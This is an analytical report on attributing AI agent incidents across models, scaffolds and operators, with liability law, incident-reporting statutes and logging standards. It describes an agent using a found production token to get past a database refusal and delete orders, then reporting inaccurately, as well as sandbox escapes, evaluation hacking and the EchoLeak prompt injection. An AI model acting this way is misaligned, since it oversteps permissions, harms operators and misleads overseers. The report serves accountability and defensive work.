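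These are averages, and the models' scores sometimes moved in opposite directions. On questions that test whether a model resists agreeing with the user, map-reduce lowered Opus 4.6's score by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8, so an average change near zero doesn't show that each model's tendency persists. The questions were also short, and models in the ReAct loop used a tool in only about a quarter of runs, so the results provide little evidence about long tasks in which an agent encounters refusals and missing files.

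A convincing test would run each of several models with each of several scaffolds that differ in something likely to affect the tendency. For the shop's agent, the scaffolds could differ in what happens after a refusal. The tasks, tools, permissions and time limits would stay the same, and each pair would run many times. Researchers would set the margin in advance and apply it to each model separately. They would also include at least one scaffold that nobody had used in forming the claim. If a model's rate stayed within the margin across all the scaffolds, they could attribute the tendency to the model, at least for scaffolds of the kind tested.

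Descriptions of an agent's behavior should count what the model requests as well as what the scaffold carries out. Otherwise, a scaffold that blocks every deletion would make all models look equally careful. Jha and colleagues handle this by recording separately whether an agent planned, attempted or completed each behavior.

Such a test requires many questions. Gringras calculated that 500 questions per condition would usually be enough to detect a drop of about 5.8 points for one model on one benchmark. Testing every pair to a margin of two points would take several times as many. A smaller test could check only whether the models rank in the same order in every scaffold, which may be enough for a buyer choosing between them.

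### What an evaluation report should disclose

Zhang and colleagues want every benchmark result to come with a "Harness Card", a description of the scaffold in seven parts:

- **Execution:** the sandbox and the limits on steps and time.
- **Tools:** the tools available, their definitions and the form in which errors come back.
- **Context:** how much history the model sees, how the scaffold condenses it and what it keeps in memory.
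- **Scheduling:** the loop and the rules for retrying or handing over to someone else.
- **Observability:** what the logs record.
- **Verification:** any checks on the model's output.
- **Governance:** permissions, limits on side effects and the points where a person must approve.

One objection is that separating the model from its scaffold is artificial because users deploy them together. Zhang and colleagues accept this for deployment but reply that a ranking of models is meant to compare the models themselves. They recommend testing every model with the same disclosed scaffold, or testing at least two models with each of at least two scaffolds. A ranking from a single scaffold holds only for that scaffold. Testing with two scaffolds can reveal an interaction between model and scaffold, but two are too few to show that a tendency persists across scaffolds in general.

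The report also has to name the exact versions of the model and scaffold, the reasoning setting, the tasks and the number of attempts. It should explain how it counted crashed attempts, since that decision alone halved the largest gap in Starace's study. Wang and colleagues ask for the answer rate beside the score, so that readers can tell wrong answers from missing ones.

A description of the scaffold needs to include whether each feature was used, as well as which features it had. In the finished products that Wang and colleagues tested, the scaffold condensed the history in only 2 to 5% of runs, so condensing could explain little of the difference between the products. But in their own scaffold, which had a smaller limit on the model's input, 67 of 72 browser runs with Qwen3.6 exceeded the limit without condensing, and the success rate fell by 39 points.

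If a company discloses its scaffold, someone else can run a competitor's model in it. As Zhang and colleagues acknowledge, disclosure won't stop the company from choosing the scaffold that most favors its own model.

A card for the shop's agent would record the standing instruction not to ask questions, how refusals came back to the model, and that the approval prompts were off. It probably wouldn't mention the production token in deploy.env, because that file belonged to the shop's project, not the scaffold.

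## Describing the operator's decisions, and who answers for the agent

The operator's decisions are a practical unit of analysis because they are causes the operator can change, and the people who made them can usually explain why. The shop can move the production token and turn the approval prompts back on in an afternoon, but it can't retrain the model and may never learn what the agent was aiming at.

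Accounts that describe only the model miss these causes. *The Mechanisms of AI Harm*, from the Georgetown University research center CSET, lists three ways AI causes unintended harm: failures of the AI, failures of human oversight, and integration harm, which comes from how a system fits into the setting where people use it. CSET warns that an approach based only on models could neglect the last two. Switching off the prompts was a failure of oversight, and the stray token probably falls under integration harm.

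### Starting with what the company decided

The fullest argument for this starting point concerns OpenAI, whose agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. In *Don't Let 'Misaligned' and 'Rogue' Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability*, Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026) object to the words "rogue", "autonomous" and "misaligned" in discussions of the case. They argue that an agent can work for a long time without anyone's approval, but that people at the company chose its goals and limits, so whatever it did resulted from those people's decisions. Their report for Princeton University treats the intrusion as an example of "AI model hazards", meaning conventional failures of operational and technical safeguards, for which a company can be held accountable.

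Nguyen and colleagues also care about the order in which investigators ask questions. An investigator who first asks why the model behaved as it did has already partly accepted that the incident is a scientific puzzle, and the company can reply that nobody could have anticipated it. Nguyen and colleagues fear that such an investigation would build the company's defense. They would first ask who saw the early warnings and why the work continued, since OpenAI's own disclosures show that staff let the test continue after alerts. They point out that the report on the incident by METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies AI safety, did not cover how well the safeguards had worked.

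A Senate subcommittee, the Federal Trade Commission and several state attorneys general have opened inquiries, so the choice of unit has consequences. According to Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group that follows OpenAI's restructuring, attorneys general had already secured commitments from the company about safety decisions of this kind. The attorneys general can find out whether OpenAI kept those commitments without a theory of the model's motives, but they need to know what its employees decided about testing, supervision and restarting the work.

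A commentary in Fortune (2026) makes a similar complaint about vocabulary. Models are said to "escape", like prisoners, and to "hallucinate" rather than malfunction. The writer thinks such words benefit the companies, because people who believe that agents act on their own may forget who is responsible for them.

Nguyen and colleagues write that model outputs are "simply" the result of human processes and decisions. That is true of any machine in some sense, but it doesn't explain why different models behave so differently in similar tests. Their advice to start with the company doesn't depend on this premise, because an investigator can think that a model has a dangerous tendency and still ask first who gave it network access. OpenAI was both developer and operator, so there was only one company to start with. The shop bought its model and perhaps its scaffold from someone else, so applying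 the advice there requires a further argument about which company to start with.

### Safety outside the model

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI safety is not a model property*, argue that most questions about safety have no answer until someone specifies where and how people will use the model. Their main example is the phishing email, which tricks its reader into opening a harmful link. The email may be an ordinary request to look at a web page. The harm is in the page, which the model has no access to, so a model that refused to write phishing emails would have to refuse ordinary emails too. They conclude that most defenses against misuse belong outside the model, such as in software that scans incoming mail.

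The essay is about misuse, and its authors expect the argument to apply less strongly to accidents. The shop's case shows why. At entry 4 the model had seen the refusal and the name PROD_DB_TOKEN, which gave it some of the context it needed, but it had no way to know that the engineer had stopped reading its commands.

Engineers in older industries already judge a system's safety in the setting where it will be used. *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) gives the example of self-driving vehicles, which engineers assess for particular road layouts, speed limits and weather. The paper calls this "downstream" safety. Work on the most advanced AI models is mostly "upstream", which means it looks at what a model might do in any setting, such as evading human control.

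The best-known theory in this tradition is the one Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, set out in *Engineering a Safer World* (2011). She treats an organization as layers of control. Managers set limits for engineers, engineers set limits for machines, and each layer needs feedback on whether its limits hold. An accident can happen without any part breaking, because nobody set or enforced a limit, or because the person in charge misunderstood the situation.

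The shop had all three problems. The rule that the agent should change only test data existed nowhere except in the engineer's request. The database refused the agent's own account, but the agent could easily get around that with the token in the folder. The engineer presumably believed that the agent could use only its own credentials, which had stopped being true when a colleague saved deploy.env. The approval prompts would have corrected that belief at 14:03:20. Without them, the only feedback was an incorrect final message. Each of these choices probably looked reasonable to the person who made it, so Leveson's followers ask why it looked reasonable before they ask who was careless.

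An account of the operator's decisions has no obvious place to stop. Perhaps the prompts slowed the work because the shop was short of staff, and it was short of staff because of a budget decision. Investigators of organizations have to decide how far back to go, just as investigators who record system calls have to decide how small an event to include. A sensible rule is to stop at the earliest decision that a reader of the report could change.

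### What one operator's repair leaves in place

Suppose the shop moves its token and turns the prompts back on. That changes nothing for another shop that runs the same model and has its own forgotten file. This is the main objection to describing only the operator's decisions. Jha and colleagues found unsafe behavior after ordinary errors with every combination of model and scaffold they tried, so the next operator should expect it too.

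The tendency also doesn't seem limited to one company's models. Scientific American quotes Marius Hobbhahn, who leads the safety lab Apollo Research, on similar behavior in models from several developers. He thinks this makes a quirk of one company's training a less likely explanation, and adds that developers have "multibillion-dollar incentives" to get rid of the behavior and still haven't. The operators differ too. The UK's AI Security Institute had made none of OpenAI's decisions, but *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way* (Porcaro, 2026) mentions a test there in which a model tried to break into the institute's own evaluation systems to find answers to an impossible task.

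In *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, Cullen (2024) replied to Narayanan and Kapoor that some safety measures belong at the level of the model and others at the level of the system or its setting, and that deciding which takes judgment. Narayanan and Kapoor would partly agree, since they accept that aligning models is sometimes useful.

Hobbhahn's remark also gives operators a reason to look after their own passwords. If the developers have tried hard to remove a tendency and failed, an operator can't count on the next model to be free of it. The shop's report should therefore recommend moving the token now. The report should also go to the developer, because only someone who sees reports from many operators can tell whether the model has a tendency or one shop had bad luck.

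### Blaming the nearest person

An account of the operator's decisions can also go wrong by blaming whichever human was closest. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish compared such a person to a car's crumple zone, which protects the driver in a crash. The person had little control over the technical system but takes the blame for its failure, which protects the system and its makers. Elish's cases included the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and the 2009 crash of Air France flight 447. In both, investigators and the press focused on the errors of operators and pilots whose automated systems had given them confusing information.

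In the shop, this person is the engineer, who typed the request and switched off the prompts. But the engineer didn't put the token in the folder, and may not have known that the scaffold's standing instructions told the model not to ask questions.

A dispute about Amazon shows how much this can matter. In *An AI coding bot took down Amazon Web Services*, Rosner-Uddin (2026) reported in the Financial Times that Amazon's cloud business had a 13-hour interruption in December 2025 after engineers let Kiro, the company's coding agent, make changes. The interruption affected a system that customers use to look up their spending. Four people familiar with the matter told the newspaper that the agent had decided to "delete and recreate the environment". Employees said that the company gave its AI tools the same permissions as the people using them, and that the engineers involved had not needed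 the usual approval from a second person.

Amazon replied with a public correction that attributed the interruption to "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". The engineer's role had wider permissions than it should have, and Amazon wrote that the same thing could happen with any developer tool or a manual change. It also stressed that the event had affected one service in one of its 39 regions. It told the Financial Times that AI's involvement was a coincidence and that Kiro asks for authorization by default before it acts.

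Both descriptions can be true. The permissions were too wide, and an agent used them to delete something. Gizmodo's *Amazon reportedly pins the blame for AI-caused outage on humans* accepts that a person could have made the same error but points out that no person did. Calling the agent's part a coincidence would require knowing that engineers with the same permissions delete live environments about as often as Kiro does. Amazon told the Financial Times it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools. That is the relevant comparison, but Amazon's public statement includes no figures.

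"User error" is also a vague description of what people did. It could refer to the engineer who started Kiro, to whoever configured the role, or to the managers who let agents inherit people's permissions. According to the Financial Times, the company had set a target for 80% of its developers to use AI for coding at least once a week. Amazon responded by making peer review mandatory for access to live systems, which suggests that it saw more than one person's mistake. The phrase may still have shielded the product from blame. Amazon built Kiro, operates it and sells it to others, and a misconfigured role is less embarrassing for the seller of an agent than an agent with poor judgment.

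The Financial Times and Amazon disagreed about how many events there had been. The newspaper reported a second outage involving an AI tool and quoted Amazon as saying "in both instances, this was user error". Amazon's public statement called the claim that a second event had affected its cloud business entirely false. Both statements could be true if there was a second event but customers of the cloud business never noticed it, as Amazon had also told the newspaper.

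A similar argument broke out in March over outages at Amazon's online store. Fortune reports that an internal document first listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" as a factor in a "trend of incidents", and that someone deleted the phrase before the meeting where staff were to discuss it. Amazon wrote in its second correction that only one of the incidents had involved AI tools, and that its own systems had let a user's error spread further than it should have. *2 Ways to Correct the Financial Times at AWS (So Far)* (Quinn, 2026) dates this correction to March 11. The deleted phrase may have been wrong, but anyone who counts AI incidents from the final document will get a different total from someone who saw the draft.

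### Dividing responsibility for the deleted orders

The developer of the model, the company that built the scaffold, and the shop as operator could each have changed what happened at the shop. Their responsibility depends on what each could have foreseen, prevented and repaired.

| Party | Could foresee | Could prevent the loss by | Can repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | That the model sometimes looks for a way around a refusal, but not that this token existed | Training the model to stop and report when a system denies it access | The model's tendency, for every customer |
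| Scaffold builder | That a model with orders not to ask questions will sometimes meet a refusal | Pausing the run after a refusal, or asking before any use of a new credential | The scaffold, for everyone who installs the update |
| Operator | That a live token was within the agent's reach and that nobody was approving its commands | Moving the token or leaving the prompts on | The orders, if it has a backup, and its own settings |

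On these facts, the shop carries the largest share of responsibility. It was the only party that could have known about the token, its precautions would have taken almost no effort or money, and only it can restore the orders and tell its customers. Within the shop, the engineer knew about the prompts and the colleague knew about the token, and neither fact was very dangerous alone. Management was responsible for making sure someone checked what the agent could reach before it ran unsupervised, and a report that covered only the engineer's decisions would omit this.

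The builder's and the developer's shares of responsibility depend on facts that the shop's investigators don't yet have. If the scaffold came with the instruction not to ask questions and its manual didn't mention this, the builder bears a good deal of responsibility, because the shop had no reason to expect it. If the shop wrote the instruction itself, the shop bears that responsibility instead. The developer's share grows if its own tests had shown the model searching for credentials after a refusal and it didn't warn customers. Many scaffolds, including Codex and Claude Code, come from the company that trained the model, which then holds both shares.

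Narayanan and Kapoor mention a principle from the economics of law that could settle some of these questions: responsibility falls on the "least cost avoider", whoever could have prevented the harm at the lowest cost. The answer depends on how many incidents one considers. Suppose a shop needs two hours to check its folders for live tokens, and the scaffold's builder would need 400 hours to add a reliable pause after refusals. For this one deletion, the shop is the least cost avoider. If 5,000 shops use the scaffold, their checks would take 10,000 hours in total, and the builder becomes the least cost avoider. However, the pause would also interrupt harmless runs, and operators who find it annoying might switch it off, as the engineer did.

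The shares also needn't add up to a whole. Moving the token would have prevented the loss, and a pause in the scaffold or a model that stopped at a refusal probably would have too. As described earlier, the score of a model in a scaffold can't be split into fixed parts for the same reason. A court that has to divide a bill can still set percentages, but in doing so it is deciding how much each party pays. An incident report does better to list what each party could have done and leave out the percentages.

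### What liability law asks

A claim for the lost orders has to name a person or a company. In most jurisdictions only someone with legal personality can be liable, as Solicitors Journal's *Who is liable when agentic AI causes loss* explains, and an AI agent has none. Lawyers usually picture a chain in which a developer builds the system, a deployer integrates it and a user directs it. Srinivasan (2026) describes this as the assumption behind California's AB 316. Since January 1, 2026, that law has prevented anyone who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system from arguing in their defense that the AI caused the harm autonomously.

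AB 316 addresses part of Nguyen and colleagues' concern, at least in California. A company there can't escape a claim by saying that its agent acted on its own. It might still argue that nobody could have foreseen the harm, and an investigation into the model's unexplained behavior could support that argument. The law also doesn't specify how a court should divide a loss among the people in the chain.

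Each of the main legal theories needs a different description of the event. Negligence depends on whether someone took reasonable care, so a claimant has to show what people decided before the run and what they knew. In a product liability case, the claimant looks for a defect in what the company sold, which for an agent usually means the model and its scaffold. Frankfurt Kurnit's *Agentic AI Part II* notes that product liability grew up around physical objects and that software complicates it. The EU's new Product Liability Directive counts software as a product and makes its maker strictly liable for defects. Member states have until December 9, 2026 to implement it, according to *Legal framework for AI agent liability remains undefined*.

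Porcaro argues that American courts should treat advanced AI as an ultrahazardous activity, like blasting with explosives, because it creates risks to digital infrastructure that no one can fully remove. Someone who carries on such an activity generally pays for the harm it causes, however careful they were. A claimant would then need to show what the agent did, what harm followed and whose activity it was. The agent's goal and the operator's precautions would matter much less. This approach would suit the victims of an intrusion like the one at Hugging Face, but it seems too strict for a shop that only wanted to clear some test data.

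Legal scholars disagree about how much the law has to change. According to The Regulatory Review's *Regulating Agentic Artificial Intelligence*, Maarten Herbosch of KU Leuven argues that existing tort law needs targeted refinements and that its difficulties with AI are confined to complex systems and those that benefit third parties. Research ICT Africa's *Who is responsible for agentic AI?* describes wider gaps, because the law usually looks for human intent, foreseeable harm or clear causation, and all three may be absent with AI. It proposes making service providers liable, since they are often best placed to compensate people. Rossini (2026), in *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?*, finds that essential gaps remain, especially for model developers. This fits the division above, where the developer's share was the hardest for the shop to establish.

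### Which incidents someone has to report

Laws on reporting incidents also choose a unit of analysis, and the main American ones have chosen the model.

| Law | In force | Who must report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | January 1, 2026 | Developers of frontier models, to the state's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
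| New York's RAISE Act | January 1, 2027 | Developers of frontier models, to the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| Article 73 of the EU AI Act | In practice, probably from December 2, 2027 | Providers of high-risk AI systems, to national authorities or the EU's AI Office | 15 days after becoming aware, sooner for deaths and the most serious disruptions |

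A frontier model under SB 53 is one whose training took more than 10^26 computing operations. The text of the law, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), recognizes four kinds of "critical safety incident":

- Someone gains unauthorized access to a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, or changes or steals them, and this leads to death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk comes about and does harm.
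- The developer loses control of a model and this causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

Under SB 53, a risk is catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over a billion dollars of damage. The incident must also involve certain conduct by the model, such as evading its developer's control or carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight. A company that calls its agent's attack autonomous gains nothing in court under AB 316, but that description brings the attack closer to SB 53's definition. Saying that its staff supervised the agent throughout moves the attack further from that definition.

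KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reported that SB 53 did not oblige OpenAI to report the Hugging Face intrusion. The intrusion caused no known deaths or injuries, and nobody has estimated the damage at close to a billion dollars. KQED also wrote that the law excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running, but the exclusion applies only to the fourth kind of incident, and only to tests designed to bring out deception of the developer. OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. Whether the law covered the intrusion therefore depends on whether the agents deceived OpenAI in a way that showed a materially higher catastrophic risk.

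That is partly a question about what the agents were trying to do, which researchers couldn't fully settle for Mythos 5 even with many replays. SB 53 gives a developer 15 days to report an incident. The RAISE Act allows only 72 hours but is more realistic on this point. Gluck (2026) explains in *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act* that the 72 hours can also start once the developer knows enough for a "reasonable belief" that an incident has occurred, so the developer doesn't have to be sure.

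Otherwise the two laws are close. Gluck's comparison treats their definitions of an incident as identical, but it includes loss of property in the third kind of incident, and the enacted California text does not. Both laws require the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short plain statement of what happened, and whether the developer was using the model internally. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and its amendments on March 27, 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Only the state can enforce the act, because it gives victims no right to sue, as IRMI notes.

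Neither law places a duty on operators. JD Supra's *From Transparency to Oversight* notes that the RAISE Act doesn't regulate those who deploy AI as a separate class. Matias and Zhang (2026), in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, think this is a mistake. They argue that a threshold based on computing power can't account for agents, and that the developer of an openly published model may never see what people do with it. They would judge risk by an agent's autonomy, tools and setting, and collect reports from everyone in the chain of deployment.

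The FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress, would lower the threshold for harm. *Congress moves at tech pace*, an online analysis of the bill, says a developer would have to report any loss of control of a model within 72 hours, even if it harmed no one. The analysis interprets this as covering every model that breaks out of its testing sandbox. The Hugging Face intrusion would have qualified easily, with no need to show deception. But the requirement still concerns a developer's loss of control of its model, so a misconfigured role like the one at Amazon would probably not count.

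The EU's AI Act comes closer to describing the whole system. Article 73 requires the provider of a high-risk AI system to report any "serious incident". An incident is serious if the system directly or indirectly led to a death or serious harm to health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The provider is whoever puts the system on the market under its own name, so it may be the scaffold's builder rather than the model's developer. A deployer, the Act's term for an operator, must also tell the provider about any serious incident it identifies. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that the EU's AI Office has sole supervision and will receive the reports when one company makes both the model and the system.

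It is not entirely clear when this duty begins. A set of 2026 amendments, the Digital Omnibus, postponed the rules for high-risk systems from August 2, 2026. They now apply from December 2, 2027 to systems used in fields such as employment and education, and from August 2, 2028 to those built into regulated products (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*). The postponed provisions are sections 1 to 3 of the Act's third chapter, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Article 73 is in a later chapter, but it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that define those systems are among the ones postponed, so it probably has little practical effect before December 2027. The Commission is still preparing its guidance on these reports, according to the Council of the EU. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models have a separate duty under Article 55 to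 report serious incidents to the AI Office.

None of these laws would require anyone to report the shop's deletion. The shop trained no frontier model, nobody died, and routine database maintenance isn't a high-risk use. If the shop has customers in the EU, it may have to report the loss anyway, because the General Data Protection Regulation counts the accidental destruction of personal data as a breach. It would have 72 hours to tell the data protection authority roughly how many people and records were affected, what the likely consequences were, and what it was doing about them. The duty would fall on the shop as operator, regardless of why its agent deleted the data.

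## Linked records, and what current logs keep

The shop's notice to the data protection authority needs several descriptions of the same event. The number of lost records comes from the result of one call. The measures to prevent a repeat depend on what people decided before the run and on whether the agent is likely to search for a token again. With only one kind of record, the shop could complete only part of the notice.

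It therefore makes sense to keep records at several levels and link them. In a linked record, each entry has an identifier, and each higher-level statement lists the entries that support it. "The agent got around a refusal" would point to entries 2, 3 and 4 of the shop's log. "Nobody was approving its commands" would point to an entry from a week earlier in the history of the scaffold's settings. Readers who doubt a statement can check its evidence, and if they reject the statement, they can still use the entries it lists. Anthropic could revise its account of what Mythos 5 had believed without changing the record of what the agent had uploaded.

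### Testing each possible cause

The three kinds of cause that Ezell and colleagues distinguish are a way of deciding what such a record should contain. Their approach comes from accident investigation, and one of their models is the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System (HFACS), which aviation investigators use. HFACS sorts causes into four levels:

- **Unsafe acts**, such as a pilot's slip in a practiced skill.
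- **Preconditions for unsafe acts**, such as the physical environment.
- **Unsafe supervision**, such as planning an inappropriate operation.
- **Organizational influences**, such as the company's processes.

An accident usually has causes at more than one level, so investigators start with what the pilot did and then trace the causes at higher levels.

For agents, Ezell and colleagues start with system factors, which stay the same wherever people use the agent. These are the training data and feedback, learning methods, standing instructions and scaffold. In April 2025, for example, an update made OpenAI's GPT-4o excessively flattering, and OpenAI suspected that the cause was a combination of changes that had each looked beneficial on its own. Contextual factors are specific to a particular use. They are how someone defined the task, which tools the agent had, and what information reached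 it. Cognitive errors are failures to notice something, understand it, choose well or carry out the choice. They come last in the chain, and the other factors help produce them.

The word "cognitive" doesn't commit an investigator to a theory of machine minds. Ezell and colleagues define these errors as observable flaws in what an agent outputs or does, and use the four functions to generate hypotheses. For the deleted orders, their scheme suggests at least these:

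| Possible cause | Kind of factor | Evidence that would test it | Who could supply it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The instruction not to ask questions pushed the model past the refusal | System | The full instructions, and replays with and without that line | The shop |
| Training had rewarded the model for getting past refusals | System | Training records and change logs | The developer |
| The agent could reach a token it didn't need | Contextual | The agent's permissions, and how it got the token | The shop |
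| The model overlooked the name PROD_DB_TOKEN | Cognitive (observation) | Visible reasoning, and the exact input at each step | The shop, if its scaffold saved them |
| The model noticed the name but took the database for a test copy | Cognitive (understanding) | The same | The same |
| The model knew what the token opened and used it anyway | Cognitive (decision-making) | Visible reasoning, and replays with a plain warning | The shop, if it can restore the database |

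The two explanations so far are a mistake and a push to finish. The scheme divides the mistake into an observation failure and an understanding failure, which is useful because they need different fixes. If the model overlooked the name, the scaffold could display each command's target more prominently. If it misunderstood the name, the shop could explain in the standing instructions what "PROD" means.

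Ezell and colleagues also include a table matching each type of information to the factors it can reveal. User prompts and tool details help only with contextual factors, and system documentation only with system factors. Visible reasoning, the model's actions and basic data such as times and identifiers help with contextual factors, system factors and cognitive errors. The table doesn't list prompts or outside information as evidence of cognitive errors. This seems too narrow, because an investigator can't tell whether a model overlooked a name without first checking that the name was in its input.

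The scheme has a larger gap for cases like the shop's. HFACS would classify switching off the approval prompts as unsafe supervision. Ezell and colleagues have no equivalent category, so an investigator would have to put it under the scaffold or the context, where it would look like a technical setting rather than someone's decision. For borderline cases, they advise choosing the category that best helps to identify a fix. For the shop, it would be simpler to restore the two upper levels of HFACS and ask who supervised the run and what management had checked.

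### What to report and what to keep

Ezell and colleagues recommend that incident reports give the exact versions of the model and system, basic facts about the tools, and activity logs with the sensitive parts removed. Developers and deployers would keep the complete logs and hand them over if someone investigates further. They would also keep change logs, the scaffold's inputs and outputs, the state of each tool before, during and after its use, and a note of how the agent gained access to each tool.

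That last item would have helped the shop. Ezell and colleagues' examples are credentials from the user, credentials from the developer, and an account the agent created for itself. A token that the agent found in a file fits none of these, so a form that offered only those options would omit the most important fact about the deletion.

The EchoLeak vulnerability could be only partly explained without the fuller record. Researchers found that an email with hidden instructions could make Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, reveal confidential data without any action by the user, a flaw Microsoft then fixed. From the public information, Ezell and colleagues could tell that the scaffold hadn't filtered the email or blocked the output, but not whether the model had mistaken the hidden text for a real request or had recognized it as malicious and complied anyway. To find out, an investigator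 would need the email as the model received it, the intermediate prompts and the visible reasoning.

### Fields for autonomy, tools and identity

In September 2026, *Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026) proposed more detailed entries for reports of attacks on agents, drawing on 23 experts from universities and companies. It added several things to the earlier framework, including everything the agent reads from and writes to its memory, since an attacker may plant an instruction there long before it has any effect. Nobody attacked the shop's agent, but the paper notes that the proposed description of an agent could also be used for incidents that an AI caused itself.

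Its most useful idea for the shop is to record separately what the design allowed and what actually happened:

| Field | What it records | The shop's entry |
|---|---|---|
| Theoretical autonomy | How far the agent may act alone, by design | Asks before running commands |
| Effective autonomy | How far it did act alone at the time | Ran every command without approval |
| Available tools | What the agent could use, with versions | Shell and database client |
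| Effective tool use | Each tool used, with its inputs and results | One file search and three database commands |
| Agent identity | The account and permissions behind each call | Its own account at 14:02:31, the production token from 14:03:20 |
| Delegation chain | Who passed the task to whom | Engineer to agent |

The two autonomy fields record the approval prompts, which the shop's log left out. The tool fields have a precedent in research on Android phones, where apps often request more permissions than they use. An auditor can likewise compare the tools an agent was given with the tools it used, and remove those it never needs.

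Recording the identity behind each call helps distinguish badly managed accounts from an agent that gets around access controls. In the shop, the change of identity between entries 2 and 4 is the main evidence that the agent worked around a limit. At Amazon, the same field would presumably have shown Kiro acting with an engineer's permissions, which supports the company's emphasis on the misconfigured role. Neither entry is enough to establish who was at fault, but investigators could start from the same facts.

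The proposal is a list of fields drawn from expert opinion, and Pustozerova and colleagues haven't tested whether reports that include them lead to better diagnoses. They leave open which fields should be mandatory, how to document autonomy, and how long before and after an incident a log should extend. They also acknowledge a "semantic gap" between small events and their meaning. A log may record only where on a web page an agent clicked, when the useful fact is that it clicked "approve". A linked record should keep both descriptions and label the second as an inference.

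### Three logging practices compared

Most companies won't design a record from scratch. They'll use whatever their monitoring software, evaluation framework or agent platform produces, and these records differ a good deal.

OpenTelemetry is an open standard for recording how software runs. Its unit is the span, which represents one operation with a start and an end, such as a call to a model or the execution of a tool. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* defines names for the facts attached to each span, so that tools from different companies can read them. Only two of these facts, the kind of operation and the provider of the model, are required whenever an application runs an agent. Others, such as the agent's version, are required if available. Messages, standing instructions and tool definitions are optional, and the page warns that messages are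 likely to contain personal data.

A log could therefore follow the conventions and still be of little use to the shop. According to OpenTelemetry's *Inside the LLM Call*, a log includes the full content of tool calls and results only if someone opts in. Without that content, the log might show that a tool ran at 14:03:20 and returned no error, but nothing about the database or the 48,210 rows. The conventions are also still in development, according to TrueFoundry, a company that sells AI infrastructure, though the current version now has a separate operation for planning.

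Evaluation transcripts are designed on the opposite assumption, that someone will want to read what the agent wrote. Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's evaluation framework, is a well-known source of them. Each transcript keeps the messages, tool calls and results in order, so an evaluator can follow the run without choosing in advance what to look for. How much it records about the agent's surroundings depends on the framework and how the evaluator set up the test.

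*Reasoning provenance* records add the agent's reasons. In *Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents*, Vispute and Kadam (2026) propose that an agent fill in three fields at every step: why it chose the action, what it concluded from the result, and how that changes what it will do next. The record also keeps each version of the plan and the reason for revising it. Their system is meant for companies that run the same agent hundreds of times a day and want to compare its behavior across runs.

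| | OpenTelemetry conventions | Evaluation transcripts | Reasoning provenance records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit of recording | A span, such as one model call or tool execution | A message, tool call or result | A step, with its reasons, calls and conclusions |
| Who writes the entry | Monitoring code in the application or scaffold | The scaffold or evaluation framework | The agent, with separate software recording the calls |
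| Reasoning | No field of its own, but recorded messages may include it | Visible reasoning, if the provider returns it | The agent's stated reasons, in fixed fields |
| Permissions | No field | Depends on the framework and the test | The scope of permissions and who granted them |
| Scaffold version | An agent version, if available | Depends on the framework and the test | Agent and prompt versions |
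| Questions it cannot answer | Why the agent acted, and what it was allowed to do | What people decided before the run, and whether the visible reasoning is complete | Whether the stated reasons drove the action, and why people granted the permissions |

None of the three would show why the engineer switched off the approval prompts. A provenance record comes closest because it includes permissions, but only as they stood when the run began. The shop would also need a history of changes to its settings, including who made each change. Many companies already keep one for their other software, and linking it to the run requires little more than a shared identifier and a date.

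### How reasoning provenance records work

Vispute and Kadam illustrate their proposal with an agent that investigates failed connections to a company's database. The agent plans to check name lookup, then the listeners (the programs that accept connections on each machine), then the network and any recent changes. Name lookup works, so the agent records that it has ruled this out. It then finds that the listener on the third machine is down. It records that this explains the failed connections but not why the listener went down, and writes a second plan with a pointer to the step that prompted the change. It concludes that the machine had run out of memory, and lists the steps that support this conclusion and the explanations it rejected.

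Vispute and Kadam argue that nobody could reliably reconstruct such a record afterwards from the messages and calls alone. In two runs, the agent might check the listeners at the same point, once because it is working through the system from top to bottom and once because it has recognized an error code in the complaint. The calls would be identical. A reader might find the reasons in the model's text, but the model would word them differently in each run and sometimes leave them out. Vispute and Kadam accept that software can extract reasons from the text after the event, but they argue that the results would be too inconsistent to compare across a thousand runs.

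The links can also expose a weak argument. The agent in the example rules out a network fault because "all nodes" were reachable, and cites the first step as evidence. But the only call in that step was a name lookup, which returns the addresses of machines without showing whether anything can connect to them. The conclusion may be true, but the cited step doesn't support it, and a reader couldn't tell that from the verdict alone.

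This sort of record also lets a company test a new model on old incidents. In what Vispute and Kadam call a mock replay, the new model works through a past investigation and receives the tool results from the original run, so it touches no live system. Developers can then check whether it reaches the same conclusions. However, the recording has no results for actions the original model didn't take. If a better model had responded to the shop's refusal by asking the engineer for access, the recording would contain no reply. For such cases, researchers need a restored environment like the one Canale and Soulis used.

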